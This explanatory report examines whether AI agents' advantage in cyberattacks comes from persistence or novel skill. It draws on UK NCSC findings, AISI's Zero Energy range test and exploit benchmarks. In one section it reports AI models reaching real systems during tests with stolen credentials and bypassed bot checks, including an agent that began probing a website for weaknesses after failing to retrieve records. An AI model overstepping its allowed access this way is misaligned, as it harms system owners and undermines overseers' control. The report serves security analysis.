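# Persistence or Cleverness: What Gives Autonomous AI Agents Their Advantage in Cyberattacks

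## What persistence and cleverness mean in a cyberattack

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, damage or take over a computer system without its owner's permission. Attackers have long used software for repetitive work and made the decisions themselves. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools in a loop, choosing each step based on the results of the last, so it can make the decisions too. People disagree about what gives these agents their advantage. One possible source is persistence, the ability to try familiar weaknesses everywhere, at any hour, without tiring. The other is novel capability, the ability to find a weakness or devise a technique that was not already known.

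Within a week, British government bodies published evidence for both persistence and cleverness. On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, described a rise in AI-assisted attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. On 1 December the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Two OpenAI models had broken into a well-defended simulated network without human help, using routes its designers had not planted. The same day, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

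These findings are compatible because the NCSC described real attackers, who run freely available attack software on cheap open models or illegally resold access, while AISI described a test of two of the strongest models with their safeguards switched off. But the findings have different implications for three practical matters.

Whether AI agents gain their advantage from persistence or novel capability most obviously affects which systems are at risk. If the advantage comes mostly from persistence, the main risk is to neglected machines. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a similar assessment from the NCSC, that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. If the advantage comes mostly from novel capability, careful organisations are exposed too.

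The right defence also changes. The NCSC says ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Such practice helps less against a flaw with no available fix, where defenders have to rely on detecting intruders and limiting what they can reach.

According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*, OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" level if it can either develop working attacks on unknown flaws across many hardened systems, or plan and carry out a whole attack on a tough target from a high-level goal. Both criteria concern the hardest thing a model can do, so they may give no warning of a model that meets neither but still multiplies the number of ordinary break-ins.

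### Flaws, bad settings and stolen credentials

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do something its maker never intended. The maker fixes the flaw by issuing a patch, but the flaw remains on each machine until its owner installs the patch. An exploit is the technique or code an attacker uses to take advantage of a flaw.

A misconfiguration is a fault in how someone set up a program, such as a database left open to the whole internet or an account with far more rights than its user needs. The program itself may have no defects. A patch can't fix a misconfiguration because only the owner can change the setting. Resilient Cyber's *A Look at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre's Vulnerability Management Guidance* also distinguishes software defects from configuration problems.

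Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that a system uses to recognise its users. An attacker who has a valid credential doesn't need to find a flaw in the system, because it lets them in as it would the owner. This simple method is common. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of these cases involved basic methods, including the reuse of exposed credentials.

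A known weakness is any flaw, exposed service, leaked credential or bad setting of a kind that defenders already know how to fix, though they may not have done so. The NCSC's *A method to assess forgivable vs unforgivable vulnerabilities* grades flaws by how hard the remedy is to apply and calls only those with easy remedies "unforgivable". MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that maintains reference lists for the security trade, named 13 unforgivable flaws in 2007, and the NCSC found that most of them still existed in some form. The NCSC's older guidance, *Cyber Security* (2021), attributed the majority of incidents to publicly disclosed flaws. Its 2026 annual review found that even hacks linked to states still often relied on flaws that victims had not patched in time, although a patch existed, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming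 months, warns cyber chief*.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the people who could fix it don't know about. NIST, the American standards agency, defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability in hardware, firmware (the software built into a device) or software.

The boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. Suppose a widely used program contains an unnoticed mistake of a type that textbooks have described for twenty years. It makes sense to count the mistake as a zero-day, since the organisations that run the program have no patch to install, but finding it may have taken more persistence than cleverness.

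### What an agent adds to a script

Persistent automated attacks are much older than AI agents. Vulnerability scanning, which automatically checks many systems for known weaknesses, is already fast, inexpensive and exhaustive. Attackers also write scripts, which carry out a fixed sequence of steps. Both can handle only the situations their programmers foresaw. When a system gives an unexpected reply, a script either stops or continues to the next step regardless.

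An agent chooses its next step based on the reply it gets. A scanner might report that a file is open to the public, while an agent can read the file, recognise that one line is a password, and work out from the surrounding text which other system the password belongs to. This is not new in security, and a competent person would do the same. But a list of steps written in advance could not have included this one, because it depended on what was in the file.

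As Martin relays it, the NCSC compares the agents with human attackers who lack agent software and finds that the agents work faster, search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run at scale. Scanners already offered speed, exhaustive search and low cost, but a fixed list cannot learn from failure. The agency also judged that the agents' tools give them nothing a typical attacker could not already get, so the gain comes from how the agents choose and combine those tools.

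Hacking suits this loop unusually well. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has argued that attackers have a clear measure of success because an exploit either works or does not. Martin reports that Chismon thinks automated tools handle such signals well. An agent that can tell when a step has failed can try something else. But these attempts also create activity that defenders can notice, and the NCSC considers current agent attacks easy to detect.

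### Three things that persistence runs together

In this report, "persistence" means continued, exhaustive trying, across many targets or many attempts. In security, the word usually means keeping access after a break-in, and MITRE's entry for *Persistence* covers the techniques intruders use to keep their access to a system through restarts and changed passwords. Security professionals do use the everyday sense in the term "advanced persistent threat", which NIST applies to a skilled and well-resourced adversary that pursues its aims repeatedly over a long period and adapts to the defender's resistance.

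Even in the everyday sense, the word covers three different activities.

One kind of persistence is trying many targets. The attacker checks a very large number of systems for a handful of known weaknesses and breaks into whichever ones it can. It hardly matters who the victims are. The number of break-ins depends on how common the weaknesses are and how many systems the attacker can reach, and an organisation that has fixed those weaknesses is mostly safe.

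Attacking one target repeatedly is harder than attacking many targets, because the attacker can't move on to a more careless one. Each attempt starts over and may take a different approach. Language models suit this method because their output varies from run to run, so a second attempt can differ from the first. Repeated attempts can succeed only if the target has a weakness that the attacker is able to find and exploit.

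Long sustained work on one problem is different because each step builds on earlier ones. AISI studies this with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to solve Zero Energy, the harder range that the OpenAI models solved, when AISI tested the model in November.

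This last activity may not belong under persistence. To do fifteen hours of useful work, an agent must remember what it has learned, abandon dead ends and recover from its own mistakes. A fair amount of the disagreement about agents is over whether to call that stamina or skill.

### Two things that cleverness runs together

Most people imagine a brilliant hacker as someone who finds flaws that nobody knew about. Patching cannot protect against such a flaw, at least until the software's maker learns of it.

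The other kind of cleverness is combining known weaknesses in a way that no list contains. As a security engineer at Britain's Ministry of Justice explained in *System vulnerabilities* (2018), the industry's standard scoring system rates the severity of each flaw separately. Organisations then tend to patch critical and high-rated flaws quickly, medium ones over some months, and low-rated ones perhaps never. But an attacker may be able to use one low-rated flaw to take over a machine and another to move further into the network, making the two together as serious as a flaw rated near the top.

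Combining known weaknesses in this way counts as a novel capability if the technique was not already known. Such a chain is still much easier for defenders to deal with than a zero-day, because fixing any one essential link breaks it and the fix already exists. A zero-day may have no fix until someone other than the attacker discovers the flaw.

We cannot always tell from a successful attack which kind of cleverness it needed. Constantin reports that the models in the Zero Energy test formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The models were therefore doing more than working through a list. But a route that nobody planted can depend on an undiscovered flaw, an accidental misconfiguration, or both.

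### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All of n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
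|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

An attacker who fails 99 times in 100 therefore has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and is nearly certain to in 500. The same row of the table shows that an evaluator who gives a model with that success rate only ten attempts will see no success about nine times in ten, and may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

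When p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small, skill and repetition are nearly interchangeable. An attacker with a 2% success rate and 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, and so does an attacker with a 1% rate and 200 attempts. But if the attacker can't do the task at all, no number of attempts will help.

Every step of a long task has to succeed, so the chance of finishing falls as steps are added. If an agent has an 80% chance of success at each of 32 steps, the length of The Last Ones, its chance of completing them all at the first try is 0.8^32, or less than one in a thousand. Allowing up to three tries at each step raises the chance per step to 99.2% and the chance of finishing to about 77%. The 80% rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that the agent can tell when a step has failed and that a failure does no lasting harm, such as alerting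 the defender. Still, the example shows how much of what looks like mastery of a long task could come from retrying its steps.

Everything above assumes that attempts are independent, which may well be false. Imagine that one system in a hundred has a certain weakness and the other 99 do not. An attacker who tries 500 systems chosen at random will almost certainly get into at least one. An attacker who tries a single randomly chosen system 500 times still has only a 1% chance, because every failure has the same cause. The average success rate per attempt is 1% in both cases. So the formula is more reliable for attacks on many targets than for many attempts at one. It can also underestimate an agent that learns from its failures, since such an agent should do better on later attempts. This report later tests the assumption against evidence from fuzzing (testing a program with very many automatically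 generated inputs) and from repeated runs of AI agents.

There are three main views on where the advantage lies. The first is that most of it comes from persistence, because known weaknesses are plentiful and agents can look for them everywhere. The second is that the larger part comes from new skill, because recent models find flaws and routes that earlier automation could not. The third is that agents combine the two, because capable models are getting cheaper to run and attackers can now afford to repeat skilled attempts.

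## The case that persistence is the main source of advantage

People who think persistence matters most can accept that the best AI models find new flaws. Their claim is about the extra risk that agents create, and it rests on three premises:

1. Most organisations have at least one known weakness somewhere in their systems.
2. Human attackers miss most of these weaknesses, because looking for them is dull and costs too much.
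3. AI agents can look everywhere at little cost.

Those who see persistence as the main advantage conclude that most of the risk agents add requires no new skill. They accept that a few very damaging attacks may depend on novel capability. They also leave open how agents would fare against an organisation with no known weaknesses, because they think such organisations are rare.

It is more plausible that most organisations have a known weakness than that most machines do. By the earlier arithmetic, if one machine in a hundred has one and the weak machines are scattered at random, a network of 500 is almost certain to contain at least one. Real weaknesses probably cluster, because an owner who neglects one machine tends to neglect others, so some networks will have dozens and others none. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of trials in which departments used frontier models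 to search their own services, reports 407 findings. They included critical weaknesses that could let an outsider get past a login or run programs on a government system. This count doesn't show what share of systems is weak, but it suggests that a determined search of a large organisation will find a weakness.

The second premise explains why attackers mostly didn't make the same search years ago, though they could have. Somebody had to read through thousands of files and settings to find the one that mattered, and most of that work led nowhere. In its post of 24 November 2026, the NCSC gave the example of a forgotten key or an unprotected API (an interface through which programs exchange data). Martin quotes the agency as writing that such an oversight "might once have gone unnoticed for years", but attackers can now find it in minutes.

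### Rob Joyce's version of the argument

The argument predates AI agents. In January 2016 Rob Joyce, who then led Tailored Access Operations, the US National Security Agency's (NSA) hacking unit, gave a rare public talk at the USENIX Enigma security conference in San Francisco. He told the audience that for any large network, "persistence and focus will get you in", according to Engadget's *Zero-day exploits aren't as important to the NSA as you think* (2016). Good Morning America also carried his next remark, that other ways in are easier, less risky and often more productive than zero-days, which he said many people imagine government hackers relying on as a master key. One common way in, The Register (2016) reported from the same talk, was a publicly listed flaw that the victim hadn't patched.

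Joyce had unusually good evidence because he knew how his own unit's secret operations had worked, while most people who study attacks see only the ones that victims detect. But he was also speaking for an agency with an interest in what the public believed about its methods. Schneier, in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, found nothing very surprising in the talk and thought the most important question was why the NSA had put Joyce on stage. An agency that keeps flaws secret for later use has some reason to play down their importance. Still, Joyce's advice to defenders would have been poor if his claim were badly wrong.

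In 2016 this kind of persistence was expensive. Government Technology's *NSA's 'Hacker in Chief' Offers Cyberprotection Advice* presented the talk as guidance for organisations facing outsiders with unlimited resources and "an inexhaustible amount of focus", which at the time meant a handful of governments. Joyce's experience supports the claim that large networks have ways in that need no zero-day, but it doesn't show that anyone besides those governments could afford to look for them. The argument about AI agents includes the further claim that ordinary criminals can now afford this search.

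### What the NCSC reported in November 2026

The NCSC's post is the best official evidence for this view. The agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, across several sectors. The attackers were using what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, software that connects an AI model to hacking tools and lets the model choose which to run next. Security testers wrote these frameworks to test systems with the owners' permission. The agency hears most often about Artex, which the FBI says both criminals and state-backed groups have started using.

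The attacks targeted all of a victim's internet-facing systems "in quick succession", according to the UK cyber agency (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Some caused outages and others gave the attackers a position inside the network. The hacking tools were ordinary and the weaknesses were all familiar. The main weaknesses were credentials that developers had accidentally left in stored code, default passwords, services that asked for no password, faulty settings and badly protected APIs (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

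The NCSC says the change lies in "how quickly and persistently threat actors can conduct attacks" and in the low cost of doing so. According to the agency, an AI agent can exploit a weakness within minutes of finding it, and it tries every entry point and credential it comes across, where a person would try only the promising ones. The agency adds that when an attempt fails, the agent reads the error message and immediately adjusts the next attempt.

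Speed, exhaustive search and low cost all let an attacker do more of the same work. Learning from failure is harder to classify as persistence, because reading an error message and picking a better next step takes some judgement. The NCSC's wording reflects this difficulty. The tools are old, but Martin quotes the agency as saying that the frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability".

Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, had made the same case on 3 November, when he launched its annual review. Horne said Britain faced a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, reports that he blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for far too long and that attackers could now discover. Horne also accused organisations of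 getting away with "doing tech on the cheap" for decades by keeping obsolete systems running and putting off upgrades. This adds to the second premise an explanation of why many known weaknesses have survived. Their owners found it cheaper to leave them alone, which was a tolerable risk while few attackers were looking.

This evidence does not establish how much risk agents have added. When Horne spoke, Martin noted that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but those can rise without any increase in total attacks. If a criminal who used to run scripts switches to an agent and attacks the same number of victims, AI-assisted attacks increase and the total stays the same. The NCSC's observation shows that attackers are adopting agents and succeeding with old weaknesses.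 To show that agents have added a great deal of risk, someone would have to estimate how many of those break-ins would have happened anyway.

### Models under test that reached real systems

A second body of evidence comes from the AI companies' own models, several of which reached real systems during tests in 2026. Sabin (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that OpenAI alone notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems during pre-release tests. Researchers at Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI models, and the security company Corridor found further cases of agents targeting government websites, including American and Canadian ones. By early October, companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had gone outside the bounds of their tests.

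The agents used stolen logins and exposed API keys, which work like passwords for programs, and got around checks meant to block bots. Jack Cable, a co-founder of Corridor and co-author of the Transluce report, called the hacks he had seen "quite limited, quite rudimentary". He told Sabin that the models were mostly exploiting kinds of weakness that defenders had known about for decades.

Some of these agents had no instruction to hack anything. One was looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s. When it met obstacles, it began testing the website for security weaknesses as another way to get the records. Cable found it "quite concerning" that this happened at all. It is a small, clear example of persistence in the everyday sense. The agent kept pursuing its task after the ordinary route had failed, which a scanner would never do because it has no task beyond the scan.

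Unlike reports from victims, OpenAI's cases did not depend on anyone noticing an intruder, because the company alerted the organisations itself. The models also included some of the strongest in existence. If such models use leaked passwords to get into real systems, those passwords must be easy to find.

The incidents are good evidence that easy ways in are common, but they show much less about what the models could have done against a hard target. An agent with a task to finish has no reason to look for an unknown flaw when an exposed key will do, and many of the newly reported cases involved databases and websites that were already open to the public. "May have accessed" could also mean anything from a real break-in to a visit that left no mark.

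### Do investigators see only the crude attacks?

The NCSC can only describe attacks that people noticed and reported. Today's agents are easy to detect, but a careful attacker with a zero-day would be much harder to detect. So the agency might have found nothing new in its cases because the attacks that used something new went undetected.

Novel attacks could be fairly common even if none appear in the record, because they may be harder to notice than basic ones. Suppose investigators examine 100 break-ins and find that none involved a new weakness or technique. By the usual statistical standard, they can conclude that such attacks make up no more than about 3% of those that get noticed. But if a novel attack is ten times less likely to be noticed than a basic one, 3 noticed novel attacks for every 97 noticed basic ones would correspond to 30 for every 97 after adjusting for the difference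 in detection. The true share of novel attacks could therefore be 30 in 127, or nearly a quarter. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real difference in detection rates.

The bias may also get worse. The NCSC warned that agents might not stay so easy to detect if developers of future frameworks prioritise stealth. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* that Amazon executives already say attackers using such tools can move quickly and blend in, even though the tools leave recognisable traces. Threat analysts also told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malware for each victim, which makes it harder to identify the attacker.

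Those who favour persistence have a fairly good answer for ransomware, which is a large class of attacks. Ransomware attackers have to reveal themselves to demand payment, however they got in. Investigators can then trace the point of entry, although they don't always find it. If many ransomware attacks relied on zero-days, some should have turned up among the NCSC's cases. The answer is much weaker for espionage, where success means the victim never finds out. The best evidence for persistence in espionage is still Joyce's account of his own unit, which is ten years old and comes from an interested party.

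### Familiar attacks can still take skill

Another objection is that although the weaknesses were all old, a list of them doesn't show what it took to exploit them. An attacker still has to decide where to look, recognise what matters and put the steps in a workable order.

Eric Loui, an intelligence analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 about an attacker who chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI model to find a way in. The instructions were rudimentary. Johnson reports that the attacker didn't tell the agent which services to target or how to explore the network. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a type of mistake that lets an outsider pass commands to the database behind a website. Programmers have known how to prevent such mistakes for decades. But the human did almost nothing beyond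 choosing the victim, so whatever skill the attack needed came from the agent and the software around it.

Even Joyce's 2016 talk can be read as crediting skill. HotHardware's *NSA Chief Hacker Explains How To Harden Defenses* took Joyce to be crediting his team's sheer talent. A team that gets into any large network without zero-days is persistent, but its members are also expert hackers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) similarly argues that AI agents can discover new paths through systems they haven't seen before.

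The strength of this objection depends on what we compare the agents with. In an illustrative example where all the numbers are made up, one in five systems has a known weakness. Three attackers differ in how many systems they can examine and how often they find and exploit a weakness when there is one.

| Attacker | Systems examined | Chance of using a weakness that is there | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
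| Scanner with a fixed script | 10,000 | 1% | 20 |
| Small human team | 50 | 80% | 8 |
| AI agents | 2,000 | 50% | 200 |

The agents are less skilful than the human team but outperform it by examining forty times as many systems. They examine fewer systems than the scanner and outperform it entirely by being better at each one. On these figures, persistence explains the agents' advantage over people, and skill explains their advantage over older automation. The four advantages the NCSC lists are over human attackers, so it is unsurprising that most of them concern quantity.

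The best reply for the persistence side is that agents do need competence, but the competence isn't new. Any decent security tester could have found the flaw in Argentina. Attackers have always been able to hire or become such people, but there were never enough of them to examine every clinic and town council, and most of those places weren't worth a week of an expert's time. Agents supply a very large amount of this ordinary competence. Michael Morgenstern, a partner at DayBlink Consulting, told Sabin that "None of these attacks are new", but that one person with AI can now run them at scale. Heelan (2026) goes further in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, advising readers to plan for a near future in which an attacking group is limited by how much text its models can process over time, and no longer by how many hackers it employs.

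We can test this reply by imagining agents without some of their abilities. Every attack in the NCSC's account could still have happened if agents couldn't find unknown flaws or invent techniques, but most would have been too much trouble if agents weren't cheap to run and able to keep doing dull work. This supports the persistence view for the attacks seen so far. But the view also takes ordinary competence for granted. Without it, the attacks would disappear too, and models only recently became competent enough to do this work without close direction. "Persistence" in this argument now means the tireless use of a skill that older automation never had.

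Heelan's forecast supports the case for persistence but also complicates it, because he includes exploit development among the things that processing power will make possible. If he is right, repetition will produce some results that everybody would call new, and it will be harder to separate persistence from cleverness as explanations.

### How long would the advantage last?

The argument depends on a large stock of known weaknesses, which attacks may shrink. Joyce, who later became the NSA's cybersecurity director, has compared the coming years of exploitation and patching to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the undergrowth that made it so dangerous. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, predicts that AI will follow the same course as earlier hacking tools, which became standard equipment for both attackers and defenders while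 human skill continued to matter. The two sides would then compete on whatever had not yet been automated.

If that happens, novel capability will account for a growing share of the agents' advantage even if the agents get no cleverer, because easy ways in will be scarcer. The record so far gives little reason to expect this soon. Most of the flaws that MITRE called "unforgivable" in 2007 still exist, and people create new weak passwords and bad settings every day.

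## The case that new skill is the main source of advantage

Long before 2026, attackers had scanners and a large supply of known weaknesses, and scanning took very few resources. People who think skill matters most argue that persistence was therefore already plentiful and can't explain the sharp change security agencies described this year. They think the change lies in what a model can work out for itself when it encounters an unfamiliar system.

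Proponents also argue that networks where a break-in could do great harm, such as those that run power supplies or move money between banks, tend to have good defences, and that known weaknesses will rarely be enough to get through them. To use invented figures, suppose a break-in at a small firm costs £50,000 and one at a grid operator costs £500 million. An agent that breaks into 200 small firms then does £10 million of damage, a fiftieth of what it would do by breaking into the grid operator once. With a gap that large, someone might care more about the hardest target an agent can break into than about how many easy ones it can.

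Models could have become much more skilful in 2026 even if old weaknesses still caused most of the damage. There is much better evidence for the growth in skill than for a change in what causes most of the damage. The most important evidence of that growth is AISI's test on Zero Energy.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak route that the designers had planted, so a patient search always had something to find. Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, has no planted route. AISI and the security company SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the NCSC helped review the design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes separate corporate, management and research areas. The protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed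 or encrypted internal traffic and software that guards each machine against malicious activity.

To solve the range, a model had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research area. AISI gave the models only this objective, with no login credentials or internet access.

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No runs | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
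| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared this time with the five months AISI had spent on the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI spent those months building the test, not trying to pass it. Nobody has published a time for human attackers.

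AISI describes the models' work as "original and experimental security research". The models treated the range as an open problem and combined what they learned on different systems. Zorz adds that they devised new techniques for the obstacles they met, drawing on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. If those techniques were new, the models showed new skill even if every underlying flaw was a familiar type.

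GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range twelve times in a row, which is too consistent to be luck. A model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of doing that, so Astra's true success rate under these conditions is probably higher than 78%. An attacker who relies on repeated attempts at one target normally does so because each attempt is unlikely to succeed, but this model needed only one run.

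But a single run involves a lot of trial and error. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), or roughly 55 million words, though much of this was probably repeated text, since agents usually reread their earlier work as they go. An agent that stopped after its first few failed experiments would presumably have solved nothing, so the models needed persistence as well as the skill to design useful experiments.

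### Could the older model have succeeded by trying longer?

Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, with the Astra models is one way to separate the effects of skill and persistence. If Sol failed with as much time and as many tokens as the Astra models had, then persistence couldn't make up for what it lacked, at least on that budget. If Sol had a much smaller budget, its failures are weak evidence about the role of skill.

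AISI notes that Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A small number of runs also can't rule out a modest success rate. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 28% chance of failing twelve times in a row, and an attacker who ran such a model 22 times would have a 90% chance of at least one success. So the comparison shows that the Astra models are far more reliable than Sol on this range, but not that Sol could never have solved it.

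Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Sol discovered several zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. A general inability to find unknown flaws therefore doesn't explain why Sol failed to solve Zero Energy. Sol may have been worse at keeping a long investigation on course, or at combining separate discoveries into a route. If so, the new skill consists partly of sustained work, which could also be called persistence.

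### How far the caveats weaken the result

AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies when it releases a model, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer can do. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI offers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to approved security users, and monitors them. These restrictions limit who can use the skill today but do not affect whether it exists.

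The absence of defenders matters more. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for or responding to intruders. AISI says the results therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm on a live network. Fifteen hours of experiments might give an alert security team many chances to detect the attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that future tests include active defenders, because passive targets may soon be too easy to reveal differences between strong models.

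AISI also misconfigured the network, which let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. AISI had intended them to break into the outward-facing machines first. AISI says the models in effect began as an attacker who already had a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

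Much of the skill argument still holds despite the mistake, because real attackers often do have a foothold. They can get one from a leaked password or someone else's earlier break-in. RAND observed one AI model building on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. An attacker could plausibly use a known weakness to get through the edge of a network and new skill to go further. Such an attack would be evidence for both sides, but if a report recorded only how the attacker got in, readers would credit persistence alone.

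The range was also small, with no cloud systems, no real users and none of the forgotten old machines that most organisations accumulate. AISI acknowledges that a network with no cloud services is unusual today. A larger network might well have been easier to enter, because persistent attackers rely on neglected machines and careless users. It could also have taken much longer to map, and it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

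Zorz lists further limits, including a narrow goal and a Windows security feature that AISI had turned off because it worked badly in the simulation. The machines' patches dated from before September 2026, but AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Because of this gap, a model with no internet access might discover a "novel" flaw by its own efforts after the software's maker had already fixed it. That would still show the skill to find zero-days, but an organisation that patched promptly would have been safe.

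Some limitations may cause the results to understate the models' ability. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and says that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve them. It has also raised its forecasts repeatedly this year. Henry de Zoete, its chief executive, wrote on the day of publication that AISI had expected the range to hold for much longer, as Constantin reports.

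The caveats do little to weaken the finding that the models can do original security research on their own, but they are much stronger reasons to doubt that the models could take over a real, well-defended organisation.

### How the NCSC read the result

In a post published the same day, the NCSC similarly called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today.

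The agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. It singled out those that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme of basic protections, or of the Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding standard for organisations that run important services. It also expected such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders respond in time.

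The NCSC's post is hard to use as evidence that skill is what matters. The models had just broken into a network that follows many of the recommended practices, but the NCSC was still mainly concerned about organisations that don't follow them. Most of its advice was also familiar, such as taking systems off the internet where possible, retiring old ones and strengthening logins. The biggest change was that it now wants organisations to patch exposed systems within hours instead of days.

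The post's points about timing do support the skill argument. AISI reporting suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards, trail the strongest models by four to six months. The NCSC therefore expects open models to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. It says organisations should probably treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Attackers were no less persistent in 2025, so the agency must believe the models' growing ability has changed the risk.

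### Tests on real products

A simulated network can contain flaws that its builders introduced by accident. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests avoid this problem by using real software and hardware. A model that solves one of the challenges has compromised a current, commonly used system under controlled conditions, so even the lowest tier requires much more than trying default passwords.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with Sol at each level of difficulty. The last column below is this report's own calculation for repeated attempts, which treats each percentage as the chance of success per attempt and assumes that attempts are independent.

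| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol attempts needed to match one by Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 7 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 3 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 3 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | – |

On these assumptions, the newer model's skill is worth between three and seven attempts by the older one. An attacker with money to spare could buy the extra attempts. But if Sol's attempts are not independent, and it solves the same 17% of hard challenges every time, the extra attempts will add nothing. Telling these cases apart would require the results of repeated runs on each challenge.

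The results by tier also support the skill view less than the overall improvement suggests. GPT-6 Astra gained 49 percentage points on the easy challenges, 22 on the hard ones and none on the elite ones, where neither it nor Sol solved any. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels may be a poor guide to what is difficult for a model. Still, the largest gain came from solving the challenges labelled easy more reliably.

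GPT-6 Astra also got better at carrying out attacks from start to finish. Its average success rate rose from 27% to 59% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning, adapting and recovering from failures. This fits the suggestion that Sol struggled on Zero Energy because it was weak at sustained work. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 shorter tasks at least once, though this scoring method gives credit for repeated attempts.

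The zero-days that Sol found are more direct evidence of new skill, because they were in products that people use. But Irregular reports that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had also found the most severe of them, and concludes that Sol had not crossed a new threshold. So the ability to find serious unknown flaws already existed two models before GPT-6 Astra. Sol's average cost per success was also about the same as GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

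Some apparent skill may also be memory. Models are trained on text that includes published accounts of old flaws, so a model may do well on an old flaw because its training text included the answer. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Memory may not explain the whole gap, since the newer flaws may also be harder. The 39% is still the better starting point for estimating how the model would do against a flaw that wasn't in its training text, and it is a high score for work that few people can do at all.

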